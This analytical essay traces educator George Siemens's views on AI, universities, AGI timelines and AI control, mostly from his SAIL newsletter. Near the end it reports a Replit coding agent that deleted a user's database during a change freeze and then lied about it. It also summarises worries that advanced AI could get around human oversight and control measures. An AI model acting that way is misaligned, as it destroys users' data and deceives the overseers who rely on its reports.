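# George Siemens on AGI and the speed of AI progress

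## Siemens's work and views on AI before ChatGPT

George Siemens is a learning theorist who studies how technology changes the way people gain and share knowledge. He proposed the theory of connectivism in 2005, co-taught the first massive open online course (MOOC) in 2008 and helped found learning analytics, a research field that studies data about students. He is now Chief AI and Innovation Officer at Southern New Hampshire University (SNHU), a large American provider of online degrees. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has argued that universities and society underestimate how much AI will change. By 2019 he was already asking the question behind that argument, which is what people should learn once machines do much of their thinking better than they do.

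Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that can do most of the cognitive work people can do. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of capability. Forecasters define AGI differently. One may mean a system that matches an ordinary adult on a battery of written tests, another a system that could do any remote job as cheaply as a person, and a third a system that beats the best experts in every field. If the first forecaster predicts 2027 and the third predicts 2035, they may still agree completely about how fast AI is improving, because they are predicting different events. The year by which someone thinks AGI is as likely as not also comes earlier than the year by which they are 90 percent sure of it. Some forecasters date the first working system in a laboratory, while others date its spread through the economy. Two timelines can be compared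 only after converting them to the same event and probability, and a short public remark rarely contains enough information to do that.

Siemens's early writing on AI is about a lower threshold than AGI, the point at which machines outdo people at some of the things schools teach. Machines can reach that point well before they meet any of these definitions of AGI.

### From blogs to SNHU

Connectivism grew out of how Siemens read about educational technology in the early 2000s, when he taught at Red River College in Winnipeg. He followed perhaps 50 or 100 writers through an RSS reader, a program that collects new posts from many websites. In an interview with Alex Sarlin, *What Should Universities Teach When AI Knows Everything?* (2026), he recalled learning an enormous amount this way, in no set order and from no single expert. None of the theories in the psychology textbook he was reading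 described the experience.

Siemens proposed his own theory of learning in *Connectivism* (2005), nearly eighteen years before ChatGPT. Older theories place learning inside a person's head. Siemens argued that knowledge lies in a network of people, organisations and databases, and that learning means building and using the connections. He included machines in this account, writing that "Learning may reside in non-human appliances," but he counted knowledge in a database as learning only when it reaches the right people in the right context. He also thought that facts now go out of date so fast that access to new knowledge is worth more than a stock of old knowledge, or as he put it, "The pipe is more important than the content within the pipe." Education researchers have argued ever since about whether connectivism is a theory of learning or just a set of principles.

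Siemens and Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who developed connectivism with him, demonstrated the theory in a MOOC, "Connectivism and Connective Knowledge", which they taught through the University of Manitoba in 2008. Twenty-five students paid to take it for credit, and more than 2,300 others joined without credit (Cormier and Siemens, 2010, *Through the Open Door*). The participants generated data, and in 2010 Siemens emailed colleagues to propose a conference on how educators could use it. Long, Siemens and colleagues (2011) edited the proceedings of that first meeting, in Banff, Alberta. The organisers' definition of learning analytics, which Bates reposted at the time, covers measuring, collecting, analysing and reporting data about learners to improve learning.

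In 2014 Siemens moved from Athabasca University in Alberta to the University of Texas at Arlington to set up a research lab. He left Texas in 2023. On 29 August that year he announced in his newsletter, Sensemaking, AI, and Learning (SAIL), that he was joining a project with Paul LeBlanc, then president of Southern New Hampshire University (SNHU). He wrote in *SNHU, AI Ed Conference, State of AI* (2023) that he had been pitching university presidents the idea of an "AI-first university", one designed from the start around what AI can do, and that LeBlanc was already planning something similar. Times Higher Education's *Online pioneers begin urgent pursuit of value from AI* (2024) described their method as a "clean-sheet approach", a redesign of higher education that ignores current norms. The article still listed Siemens as a professor in Texas, but his own announcement is better evidence.

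The project became Matter and Space, a venture that Siemens founded with LeBlanc and Tanya Gamby. Siemens told Allison in *George Siemens on Why Universities Must Stop Outsourcing AI* that SNHU was the only investor. The venture's learning platform was meant to cover knowledge and job skills, interpersonal skills, and well-being. Downes (2025) reported the public announcement, which featured a chatbot tutor called "Elly" and promised a commercial product in the autumn. Late that year, Downes reported that the website had disappeared and that SNHU had taken the platform in-house. LeBlanc stepped down as the venture's board chair in October 2025, according to the ASU+GSV Summit, an education-technology conference.

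Siemens told Sarlin in 2026 that he had joined SNHU "last year", which fits the date of that takeover better than the start of the collaboration in 2023. Sarlin introduced him as Chief AI and Innovation Officer, but *The Current State of Play* (2026), an EDUCAUSE Review article Siemens wrote with LeBlanc, Gamby and three others, lists him as Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer in its author's note. Critics have noticed that from 2023 onwards Siemens was helping to build a product for the change he was predicting.

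### The post-learning argument

When Grush (2014), in *George Siemens*, asked about plans for the Texas lab, Siemens wondered what would happen once tools became "more active agents" in the growth of knowledge and people relied on AI as a cognitive assistant. AI was only one of several topics in the research programme, which also included wearable computing and new kinds of credentials.

By 2019 AI had become Siemens's main subject. He gave a talk, *Moving beyond "Happy, but not hopeful"* (2019), at a world conference on online learning in Dublin. The title comes from his son's description of growing up with constant bad news. Siemens argued that people cannot help learning, and that they build institutions to suit the information technology of their time. As information piled up, they added encyclopedias, classification schemes and universities to pass it on. Digital networks then produced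 more than those institutions could handle. People responded first with data science and analytics, and then with AI, which overlaps with human thought itself. He said AI already outperformed people at many learning tasks. If machines can outlearn people, and do not have to teach everything again to each new generation, he concluded, then humanity has entered a "post-learning era", in which technology does traditional learning better and the existing institutions no longer suit the job.

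In 2020 Siemens, as sole author, published a tighter version in EDUCAUSE Review, a magazine about technology in higher education. He opens by asking what is left for people to learn when technology outperforms them on many basic knowledge tasks.

Siemens's evidence was thin by present standards. In Dublin he pointed to systems that recognised cancerous tissue, won difficult strategy games and found patterns in large collections of research papers. These systems were all narrow, and in the article he conceded that machines usually master a task only within tight bounds. He also told the audience that AI had so far meant very little in education, and that IBM's Watson had promised the world and delivered "at best, a blade of grass". But he thought narrow skill mattered anyway, because a machine's skill can be copied almost without limit even though it may not transfer to other tasks, while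 a person can apply what they learn in a new field but cannot pass the skill to a million others overnight. On this argument, universities have a problem as soon as AI is good at the particular things they teach and test, regardless of when AGI arrives.

Siemens's answer is the weaker part. He thought people would turn to "sensemaking", by which he meant fitting information together into a coherent account, and to related work such as finding their way through unfamiliar territory, making meaning and creating things. In the article he said these would likely stay outside the domain of AI, but gave no reason. He was more candid in Dublin, where he admitted that he and his colleagues were struggling to identify which human attributes would remain unique. That caution was wise, because AI systems now routinely draw many sources together into one coherent account, which comes close to his own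 definition of sensemaking. Siemens himself later worried that AI would keep following people as they moved up to more abstract work, a move he calls cognitive escalation.

Sensemaking is also hard to separate from learning, because someone judging whether an account is coherent presumably has to know a good deal already. There is evidence for this in the Dublin talk, where Siemens cited research in which students had only a "sketchy and shallow" understanding of everyday objects, and warned that learning from scattered online sources leaves people with pieces that do not fit. He concluded that teachers are still necessary. It seems just as fair to conclude that a good deal of ordinary learning is necessary too, even where a machine does it better.

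His other answer was "beingness", the side of education that concerns character, values and relationships. A medical student acquires knowledge but also becomes a doctor, and Siemens argued that this becoming is the deeper purpose of a university. His feeling for the idea comes partly from his childhood. He spent his first six years on a farm in northern Mexico, in a Mennonite community whose leaders held that technology separates people from God. He did not adopt their view, but he kept the worry about separation. Progress in AI weakens the case for beingness less than the case for sensemaking, because a student can still develop good judgment even if a machine diagnoses patients well. But beingness is a weaker explanation of why anyone would pay for the training if the machine had taken the job.

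Siemens gave no date for AGI in either text. He distrusted forecasts, including those from his own profession, and told the Dublin audience that conference speakers who get the future right are just lucky. He cited Sebastian Thrun, the online-course entrepreneur who expected only ten universities to survive, and the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who expected half of American universities to close. In the article, he cited the 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty. Siemens did make one firm prediction, calling it "inevitable", given the money behind AI, that the technology would become a mainstay of daily life and of classrooms. Later in the same talk, he said that nobody has to accept any future as inevitable. The two statements are consistent if the first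 is about whether AI arrives and the second is about what people do with it, but he did not say so.

### SAIL and the question of sentience

Much of the evidence for what Siemens thought after 2020 comes from SAIL, where quotations can easily be mistaken for his own views. An issue typically opens with a paragraph or two in his own voice, followed by a list of links, each with a short comment, a quotation from the linked page, or both. In the issue of 26 February 2023, *Escalating Cognition, AI Lies, AGI, The Law is Coming for GAI*, he introduced an OpenAI essay on planning for AGI with the phrase "Silicon Valley Stretch Goals" and pasted in a long passage in which OpenAI describes a world where everyone has help with almost any cognitive task. He added one sentence at the end, objecting that work with such risks should not be left to the self-interest of one company. That objection concerns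 who should control AGI and doesn't show when, or whether, he expected it.

Siemens's tone can also mislead readers. After noting that investment in Canadian AI had risen, Siemens, who built much of his career in Canada, added, "I personally don't trust the Canadians." The newsletter is also irregular. The SAIL archive lists 28 issues for 2023 but only five for 2024, all between 13 April and 23 May. That year he called it a "when I feel like it" newsletter. If SAIL didn't cover an AI development in late 2024, the most likely reason is that Siemens wasn't publishing it then.

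Siemens first touched on machine sentience almost entirely through links. In June 2022, a Google engineer declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Siemens led that week's issue, *AI is Sentient, Worst AI Ever, Foundation Models, Race, Special Issue* (2022), with the story. He pointed readers to where "the insanity starts", linked to a piece on the Eliza effect (people's habit of reading a mind into a simple chat program) and quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the claim "nonsense". His selection leaned against the claim, and the joke about insanity was his own, but he left the verdict to Marcus and offered no argument himself.

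He supplied one eight months later, in the opening of the February 2023 issue. It starts from two thought experiments. In the Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to answer Chinese messages fluently without understanding them. In Mary's Room, a scientist knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. Both suggest that there is more to knowing than giving correct answers. Siemens was sympathetic to that, but wrote that he was "more motivated by what an object moves us to do". He argued that a book can change a reader's life without being sentient, and that AI likewise needs only to draw people into deeper thinking.

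In SAIL's *AI is the only thing*, from May 2023, he tied the point to connectivism. Siemens holds that people are intelligent in networks and systems, whereas intelligence is usually treated as a property of an individual. "It's the network, not the node, that matters," he wrote. If that is right, any new member of the network should be judged by what it lets the rest of the network do. An AI can meet that standard by making learning and sensemaking easier, whether or not it is aware of anything.

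This is a sensible way to decide what belongs in a classroom, but it doesn't address whether AI systems are sentient or might suffer. Suffering would matter however useful the system was to its network. The comparison with a book is also convenient, because a book, unlike a chatbot, does not adjust its sentences to please the reader, and no company can alter it after the sale. Whether a chatbot understands what it is saying may also affect how often it misleads people, in which case the nature of the node does matter to the network.

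In 2020 Siemens called AI a node with a growing presence in the learning network. He revised this view slightly in 2026, telling Sarlin that AI is "more of a connector than a node" because users bring their own questions, notes and purposes to it. He also urged people to organise their knowledge so that they remain the central node.

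## The 2023 and 2024 warnings that universities underestimate AI

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Siemens used the question from his earlier talks to criticize university leaders. He thought they were treating AI as just another classroom tool, and he expected it to force them to rebuild their institutions.

On 12 April, in SAIL's *Everything changes*, Siemens granted that educators had good reason to doubt him. He complained of "next-thing-ism", the habit of announcing that a new device or program will transform education. The iPhone, learning management systems and web 2.0 had all been promoted this way. He thought scepticism about them was prudent, because each affected only one part of education, and a university is a set of systems that hold one another in place. He gave the example of the MOOC, which he had helped to create. Universities could not fully absorb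 teaching on that scale, because tuition is tied to accreditation, which is tied to reporting to the state. So it moved to companies such as Coursera, which found corporate customers.

He argued that AI was different because it affects many of these systems at once. "This time I believe it," he wrote. In his view, every theory of learning would need revising, as would study skills and ideas about creativity. Five weeks later, in SAIL's *The vision can be realized* (2023), he gave a more concrete reason. AI made it possible to provide personal tutoring, feedback adapted to each student and lifelong support at scale, which educators had long wanted to do but had found too hard or too expensive.

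He concluded that adding AI to existing courses would not be enough, but the number of things AI affects doesn't prove this by itself. The ties that defeated MOOCs are mostly legal and financial, and a better tutor does not change what an accreditor requires. AI could put pressure on every part of a university without changing how those parts depend on one another.

### Point solutions and systems change

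Siemens thought universities faced a choice between point solutions, which use AI to fix one problem inside an existing institution, and systems change, which redesigns the institution around what AI makes possible. In August 2023 he recommended a lecture on the distinction, based on *Power and Prediction*, a 2022 book by three economists at the University of Toronto. He passed on the lecture's test for when an organisation should worry, which is how much of its daily work serves its customers well and how much only guards against the possibility of failing them. If a lot of it is the second kind, AI is more likely to disrupt the whole organisation.

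LeBlanc gave a university example in a discussion with Siemens before university presidents, published by the education consultancy EAB as *Can Embracing AI Help Colleges Survive?* (2024). SNHU employed about 280 people to handle transfer credit, deciding which of a student's courses from elsewhere count towards a degree. LeBlanc expected AI to cut the number needed to about 20 within a year, and wanted to train the others for new jobs. The saving would be large, but students would still get the same credits towards the same kind of degree. For systems change, LeBlanc advised presidents to set up a small separate team and let it design a programme without regard to how the university operates today.

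Siemens had already described what such a team might build. In SAIL's *Two paths; AI as addon. AI as transformative* (2023), he imagined an AI-first university with three core elements: a profile of what a student knows and how they learned it, a "computed curriculum" that adjusts as the student learns, and programmes that quickly incorporate the skills employers want. With such a profile, a university would presumably have little need to compare course titles from another college, and its transfer office would have little left to do. He predicted that a few institutions would experiment with this model outside the traditional system, probably with private partners, and become "big winners", while the total number of universities fell.

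He expected the winners' advantages to include "life time lock-in through profiles". Lock-in benefits the university that holds the profile much more than a student who wants to leave. It is also hard to reconcile with his later advice that people should organise their own knowledge and remain at the centre of it.

Siemens later compared universities to factories at the time of electrification. He told Allison that the factories' design limited what electricity could do for them because they hadn't been built for it. The comparison makes his case well, but factory owners could eventually visit a rebuilt factory and see that it worked, and Siemens had no similar example to show. In January 2025, in SAIL's *Systems, but still about those agents*, he wrote that he had not seen a university leader meet the systems challenge. The only clean-slate project he mentioned was his own with LeBlanc,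 which they had started with no assumptions about accreditors or federal student aid. SNHU, which has to satisfy both, later took the platform in-house.

Point solutions can also be valuable. In the same issue, Siemens linked to a study in which students using an AI tutor learned more than twice as much as students in an active-learning class, and in less time. He called the impact of AI on learning "significant". A university could add such a tutor to its existing courses without changing anything else.

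### What Siemens saw in universities

Siemens's evidence that leaders underestimated AI came mostly from meetings. In late April 2023, in SAIL's *Change vs Becoming, AI Lecture Series*, he said he had met "exactly two leaders" who he was confident understood how consequential the moment was. At a workshop on 3 May he asked senior university leaders whether the risk from AI was low, medium or significant, and most chose medium. The next day he wrote in SAIL that universities were "sleep walking". He said they were holding meetings about cheating when they should have been panicking or racing to adopt AI. He thought very few had noticed that AI could finally deliver ideas such as mastery learning, in which students master each topic before moving on.

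This is weak evidence. Siemens did not say how many leaders answered, and he took "medium" to mean that AI was a serious but not fatal risk. That was a reasonable opinion about ChatGPT five months after its release. To show that the leaders were wrong, he would have needed an independent measure of the risk, and it takes more than a few years to find out whether a technology will close universities.

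By November he had a better case, because he was describing what universities had done. In SAIL's *AI & Education Groundhog's day* (2023), he wrote that after dozens of conferences he had heard nothing new, and that higher education was stuck in a "groundhog's day loop". He described each university announcing a chatbot that would soon be a tutor, then a faculty council on AI, then a list of links to other lists of links. Earlier that month, in SAIL's *Broadening Learning, ELAI, Safetey, Regulation*, he had recalled Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's remark that all American universities combined lacked the computing power to create ChatGPT, and added that they also lacked the vision and the will.

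In January 2024 he told Times Higher Education that academic leaders were asleep at the wheel and had a few years at most to act. Companies that had reached their own conclusions about AI were already selling services to universities, and he was most alarmed that universities were not competing themselves. But he admitted that he did not know the basic direction of change. AI might push higher education further towards job training, or free students and staff from tedious work and leave more time for human development.

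That admission makes his remarks at the EAB event a few months later look too harsh. There he accused universities of an "abdication of responsibility". He said a leader should either treat AI as about the biggest thing that has ever confronted the species or examine it carefully and reject it, and that he would respect a leader who did the second. There is a sensible position between these, though he saw none, and the leaders at his workshop roughly held it. Someone can think AI is important, doubt that it will be fatal, and wait for a working design before overhauling an institution that thousands of students depend on. Siemens did not have such a design in 2024. His better argument against waiting was that universities that came late to online learning had not built the skills to do it themselves, and many ended up paying outside companies to run their online programmes.

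He changed his complaint somewhat in 2025. After visiting several university systems in August, he wrote in SAIL's *Labor* (2025) that leaders clearly recognised that change was coming but lacked direction. In SAIL's *Conference, Comet, Agents* (2025), he acknowledged that some universities were attempting systems change. He linked to one plan, which began with tools and training and expected disruption by the third year, and judged it better than most but too slow.

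In *Embedding AI, not bolting it on*, Janice Kay (2025) similarly asked why British universities tended to squeeze AI tools into what they already did. Kay, a former provost of the University of Exeter, had seen the problem from the side Siemens was criticising, and she too wanted universities to become "AI-first". There is therefore fairly good evidence that universities have adopted AI slowly and unimaginatively, but it is much harder to show that the slow ones will suffer for it.

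### Hype and commercial interest

A friend of Siemens, a linguist and early leader in online learning, was one of the first people to call his warnings hype. Siemens reported their disagreement on 10 May 2023 in SAIL's *AI hype and the reality of systems change*. He answered that the hype was warranted. He argued that universities had for years been drifting away from what learners and society needed, through successive waves of technology and shifts in population and the economy, and would have needed urgent change even without ChatGPT.

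This reply defends the forecast of upheaval but weakens the claim about AI. If universities were already "teetering", as he put it, a wave of closures would not show that AI had caused them. In SAIL's *It's a Leadership Thing, All the Announcements, Environmental impact* (2025), he also recalled that at every stage since the late 1990s, through open education, web 2.0, learning analytics and MOOCs, the feeling had been that the system must change. The abstract for a talk he gave in New Zealand, posted in *Aotearoa AI Tertiary Network (ATAIN)* (2026), begins with "several decades of bold proclamations and unending hype" about the future of learning. He may still be right about AI, but his sense of urgency is poor evidence by itself.

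His old collaborator Stephen Downes thought Siemens was "quite right" about sleepwalking universities but did not agree that AI was "the only thing". Downes wrote that AI touches everything else, but that the things it touches matter in their own right. Siemens had meant that AI changes all the other things. Both statements can be true, but they lead to different priorities. A university president who believed that AI was the only thing might neglect falling enrolment and rising costs, which Siemens had listed among the pressures on universities.

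Downes was also the more radical of the two about institutions. Matter and Space, Siemens's venture, later published an article called "The AI Tsunami Is Here". *Two items from Stephen Downes* (Christian, 2025) reports that Downes found the article's framework reasonable overall but asked why such a model needed to sit in a university when it could be open to everyone throughout their lives. Of another writer's plan to embed AI in every part of a university, Downes said it was like taking every part of a train and adding flight to it. Siemens would probably agree, since he also wanted to start from scratch. But his design still included a university, and he has not given much of a reason why it should.

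Tony Hirst, a British writer on educational technology, wrote that he was starting to realise how many people lack ready internet access and cannot buy or discover things online, and that he would rather spend his time in their world than in the digital one. Downes quoted him as an example of the pushback he expected against an unsigned article, which he assumed was by Siemens, arguing that "this time is different". Downes replied that the same people were excluded before digital technology, but most of us did not notice. He may be right, but that leaves open whether a university built around AI would exclude them further. Siemens later told Allison that universities serving underrepresented students have especially strong reasons to build their own AI, because the companies treat those students as an afterthought. This would help students who are already enrolled but do little for people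 without internet access.

According to Downes's summary, Matt Crosslin, who writes about instructional design, argued that Siemens and Downes did not understand the field, that the data used to train AI was mostly garbage and that the systems were mostly junk. The complaint about the systems hardly applies to the models of 2026, but the one about instructional design could still be right, because a capable model can be used in a badly designed course.

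The warnings also raise a question of financial interest. LeBlanc told the EAB audience that he and Siemens met for coffee at a conference in April 2023, complained that colleagues and trustees did not see what was coming, and shook hands on a plan to reinvent learning. In SAIL's *Building AI University, Anxiety, Mixed results?, AI Use* (2025), Siemens said he had been building "something like an AI university" since roughly April 2023. His sharpest warnings, including the one about sleepwalking, came out in May, and he announced the project to his readers on 29 August. He had invited readers interested in an AI-first university to contact him privately, and he may not yet have had a firm offer, but readers of the May issues could not have known that he was already planning such a university with a university president.

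Siemens had made much the same argument in Dublin in 2019, so his interest in the venture can't explain why he held these views. That interest is more of a reason to be cautious about his remedies. In September 2025 he urged universities to build AI products in the same issue where he announced that about eight universities would soon start using his own.

A contributor to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025) made a broader charge, not aimed at Siemens, that the talk of AI's benefits comes from technology companies desperate to recover their investments, and that administrators and some faculty repeat the companies' advertising. Siemens shared some of that suspicion. He told Times Higher Education that trying to work out an answer himself was "a hell of a lot better" than accepting one from the big technology companies. However, the chipmaker Nvidia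 co-hosted the EAB event at which he spoke forcefully.

### Two predictions

On 17 May 2023, in SAIL's *We should all be AI-first*, Siemens predicted that "in a few years" university leaders would be buying AI to cover for the "lethargic and vision-less decision making" of the time. He based this on how universities had handled online learning. They had known since 1995 that the internet was coming, he wrote, but most were still under-prepared when they had to teach online in 2020.

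Universities began buying AI on a large scale within two years. In February 2025, Axios' *Nearly 500K students across California get access to ChatGPT* (2025) reported that California State University (CSU), a 23-campus public system, would give ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for educational institutions, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff and faculty. The cost was about $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025 and $15 million for 500,000 users in the following year, or about $30 a person, according to public records obtained by LAist. CSU awarded the contract without competitive bids, according to WYSU's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), and then renewed it for three years at $13 million a year. Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026) described a fierce debate over the product's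 cost and quality.

Siemens was right about the purchases, but it is less clear whether CSU bought ChatGPT to cover for poor planning. A little over a week before the Axios report, he described a panel on which he had urged universities to modernise their data systems. A representative of a large AI company had called that overkill and said giving students access to AI tools would be enough. CSU's contract looks a lot like what the representative recommended. But CSU's leaders have a stated aim, to make it the country's first AI-powered university system, and a spokeswoman told LAist that no other vendor had come close on price. Students and staff have not settled what the tool is for. Michigan Public, which carried the same NPR report as WYSU, described a campus survey that found mixed opinions even within individual students, who could use ChatGPT heavily, see real advantages and still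 worry about its effects. The survey covers only those who chose to respond.

If all American universities together could not have built ChatGPT, even a farsighted university would have had to buy its models from someone. Siemens recommended this himself in February 2023, when he reported that OpenAI was offering developer tools for $264,000 a year and wrote that he would sign up "in a heartbeat" if he were leading a university. He could reply that developer tools help a university build things of its own, while a finished chatbot does not. That distinction is fair, but it means that buying a licence is not enough to show whether a university planned badly.

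In the same passage, he also predicted that universities investing heavily in AI at the time would be well ahead of their peers in five years (February 2028) "in terms of students, completion, and quality of learner experience". He offered to make small bets on this with anyone willing.

Siemens's claim will be hard to settle. He did not say how much spending counts as heavy, or whether "students" means enrolment. Universities that invested early may also have been richer or already growing. SNHU grew from 2,800 students in 2003 to about 250,000 in 2024, so it would look like a winner on enrolment, but that growth began long before ChatGPT. A fair test would match early investors with universities that had similar budgets and trends in 2023, then compare how their completion rates changed.

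The University of Florida would be a good first case to check, because Siemens said in April 2023 that it had an early lead. CSU would not count, since it bought its licences two years after he offered the bet. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Edu until May 2024. Late buyers like CSU also make the bet harder for Siemens to win, because they got better models than anyone could buy in 2023. Any lead that lasts until 2028 would have to come mainly from what the early universities learned by starting sooner. Siemens seems to have expected this, because he wrote that early spending would build capacity "if accompanied by vision". He could use that condition to excuse any heavy investor that does badly, so anyone who takes the bet should hold him to the terms he offered, which do not mention vision.

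## The 2025 comments on AGI compared with published AI timelines

Neither of those predictions depends on AGI. Siemens came closest to an argument about AGI on 25 April 2025, in the opening of an untitled issue of SAIL (2025). He wrote that AI's long-term effect on higher education was largely unknown, and that in the short term AI would help students with tasks such as writing and testing themselves, without changing how they learn. He then addressed "the hype of imminent AGI". He wrote that if AI accelerated exponentially, set its own goals and completed tasks it had defined for itself, one could argue that people would be "somewhat obsolete as learning and knowledge holding entities", at least as the current education system defines them.

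That sentence is easy to misquote. Siemens described talk of imminent AGI as hype, then considered what would follow if it were true. He also said only people's role as stores of knowledge would become obsolete.

Siemens added that this had been his point in a TEDx talk the year before, very probably the one that Scapin (2024) shared in *The art of being human in the age of AI*, on an educational technology blog at Dawson College in Montreal. Scapin's short description of the talk mentions connection, community and self-identity but not AGI. This suggests that Siemens was again arguing for beingness on the grounds that stored knowledge is becoming obsolete, as he had in Dublin in 2019.

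### Three scenarios for universities

Siemens then described three futures. In the mildest, universities keep their present system and use more AI within it. He wrote that signing licences with Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be fine in that case, a large concession after two years of criticising point solutions. He partly retracted it in June, in SAIL's *The Backlash, On Device AI, A gentle singularity* (2025), where he complained that leaders would sign such licences without understanding how much control they were giving AI companies. A licence may be good enough for teaching and still leave a university dependent on its supplier.

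In the second future, AI becomes a suitable tutor, assessor and creator of course content. Siemens gave the example of a student asking o3, an OpenAI model, to turn MIT's free online lectures into a personal study plan for machine learning. Universities would then have to offer something that students couldn't get from ChatGPT. He suggested they provide maps of how the ideas in a course connect, and AI agents that teach particular skills through role play or case studies. An agent is a program that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision.

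Both suggestions are software, so an AI company could build them too. Siemens recognized this danger for other people's products two weeks later in SAIL's *AI & Human Development, Pope, AI Tutors* (2025), where he gave small education companies a few years to solve single problems before the big AI firms bought or "obliterated" them. The same could happen to agents that a university builds itself. He gave a better answer in October, writing in SAIL that universities' most durable advantages were their data about learners and, above all, community and social connection. An AI company can copy a tutoring agent much more easily than a group of classmates.

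In the third, radical future, "encoding declarative knowledge in the brains of learners", meaning getting students to memorise facts, becomes "financially foolish" because AI does better at many of the tasks that use those facts. The whole system of learning would then need to be rethought, and Siemens was perplexed that nobody seemed to be trying.

This third scenario does not require AGI, and Siemens's other comments suggest that he didn't think it did. In SAIL's *Transmutation, Assessment, Robots* (2025), a week after he described the scenarios, he wrote that AI could dramatically change knowledge work "even if it stops advancing". On 9 May he wrote that the point of knowing any particular thing was already in question, because anyone could get that knowledge by talking to an AI. In November 2023 he had said in SAIL that knowing things would matter "less and less", though people would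 still need core concepts and skills.

His sentence about AGI also combines several properties that have different effects. Whether an AI sets its own goals matters a great deal for whether people can control it, but very little for what a chemistry student should memorise. A system that answered every factual question correctly but acted only when asked would reduce the value of memorising just as much as one with plans of its own.

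The third scenario does require reliability. As long as an AI's answers about drug doses are sometimes wrong, a nurse who knows enough to question them is worth more than one who has to trust them. "Financially foolish" is also a claim about costs and returns, and Siemens gave no figures for either. Schools still teach arithmetic decades after calculators became better at it. The change would probably come subject by subject. A university's introductory programming course might be in the third scenario while its nursing school was still in the first.

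### Agents, memory and the mathematics olympiad

Siemens himself doubted the reliability of AI for much of 2025. In January, in SAIL's *Agents, Agents, Agents*, he repeated a textbook definition of an agent as something that operates autonomously, persists over time, adapts, and creates and pursues goals. He thought most products sold as agents were just tools wrapped around a language model. The AI he imagined in April sets its own goals and is close to the textbook agent, so by his own account few products came near it. He also cited a benchmark of workplace tasks on which agents succeeded only 24 percent of the time, often failing for lack of social skills or common sense. Later in January he tried Operator, OpenAI's first agent. He reported in SAIL that it could find a vegetarian recipe and order the groceries but was too experimental to be broadly useful.

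By summer he was more specific, writing in SAIL's *Agents (still), Are we getting realistic?* (2025) that no single model would do everything in education until developers solved significant problems with memory and context size. Context is the information a model can take into account at one time. A tutor that forgets what a student struggled with last month has to start again every session, and several agents that do not share context may give the student conflicting help. In SAIL's *Cheating, Agents, Context, Meta* (2025), he wrote, "Agents fail. Often." He also quoted a claim that current models lacked the maturity to pursue complex business goals on their own, and said it matched his team's experience building AI products.

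A week later, in SAIL's *Things we know, Knowledge graphs. And Agents* (2025), he listed AI's unreliability among the things that were becoming clear, but qualified it with "(currently)". He had reason to add the qualifier, given OpenAI's announcement that its AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he covered on 20 July in SAIL's *AI as Statecraft, Agents (of course), Work* (2025). He thought the quarrel over whether Google DeepMind had got there first was hiding a significant achievement, and wrote, "Barrier after barrier falls." In the same issue, he described how a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a user's database during a freeze on changes and then lied about it. He commented, "Growing pains. Or something worse."

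These two stories are compatible because they involve different kinds of task. An olympiad problem fits on a page and comes with everything needed to solve it, while an agent looking after a company's database has to remember what its user told it earlier and recognise when to stop. Siemens was right to treat agents' weakness at the second kind of task as temporary. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has moved on from competition problems to open questions in research mathematics.

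### The missing date

Siemens put no date on AGI in any of these comments, although he often had the chance. In January he relayed, without comment, a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company knew how to build AGI. He began an item in SAIL's *AI Products, America still winning, Call for Papers, Agents* (2025) with "When will we have AGI?", but the item was about an article a colleague had sent him, which ended by calling for a new theory of general intelligence. He found this ending a bit unsatisfying.

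The SAIL archive lists an issue of 5 May 2025 with "AI Timeline" in the title. Siemens usually made his titles out of the topics of the links, so the phrase is not evidence that he had a timeline of his own. The remark in SAIL's *Claude Code, Obsidian, Robots* (2025) that Silicon Valley hopes to reach AGI first, "whatever that means at this point", comes from an article about China that Siemens was quoting, though it sounds like him.

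He was more willing to give dates for devices. In that July issue he was confident that smart glasses would be ready for use in learning by mid-2026. In January he had expected the following year to be "all about robots", and in May he joked that readers could prepare for 2027. By July he thought personal robots were still "a few years out". Factory robots and personal robots are different products, but his expected dates do seem to have moved later.

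Siemens came closest to giving a date for machine superiority much earlier, in a line that Richardson (2016) quoted in *The Digital Human*: "We are the last generation that will be smarter than our technology." Taken literally, this means that machines will overtake people within a few decades of 2016. The statement is vague and may have been partly rhetoric, but it is unconditional, unlike his sentence of April 2025.

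He also thought some forecasts went too far. In the April issue he linked to a prediction that autonomous AI universities, with almost no human staff, would exist by 2030, and wrote, "That goes harder than I would." Part of his objection was that he didn't want such a university, which is no reason to doubt that someone will build one. He still expected AI to let universities serve tens or even hundreds of millions of learners, but did not say when.

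Siemens was undecided about AGI and its date, but he was sure that AI would transform society. In SAIL's *Agents, Mental Health* (2025), he declared that AI was inevitable and would reorganise society, work and war. Two months later, in June, he sounded more neutral than this when he complained that there were "no sane conversations" about AI, because its critics were mostly reacting emotionally and the people who wanted to accelerate it were "equally irrational".

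### Control and safety

Siemens had fewer doubts about the danger. In 2023 he objected to a single company overseeing AGI. By January 2025 he doubted that anyone could oversee it, and called it "naive (arrogant)" to assume that people can control AI once it exceeds their intelligence. In April he found Google's plans for AGI safety "a bit quaint", because something like AGI might easily circumvent them. In May he said he was intensely terrified by warnings of a loss of control from Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers with no obvious financial motive. In June he compared work on AI safety to an eye dropper of water on a raging forest fire.

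Siemens mostly assumed that a more intelligent system will get around a less intelligent overseer. That is a serious worry, but control also depends on what the system can access and who is watching it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published the week he made the "quaint" remark, proposes monitoring a model and restricting its access, among other measures, in case it works against its developers. Those measures might fail against a much more capable system, but Siemens did not explain why they would.

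Siemens made a better argument in July, after Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had "gone off the rails" in public. He wrote that if developers had trouble containing existing models, the future looked alarming. This argument is based on an actual failure and does not assume that a superior intelligence always wins. However, one company's failure is limited evidence about what a more careful developer could do.

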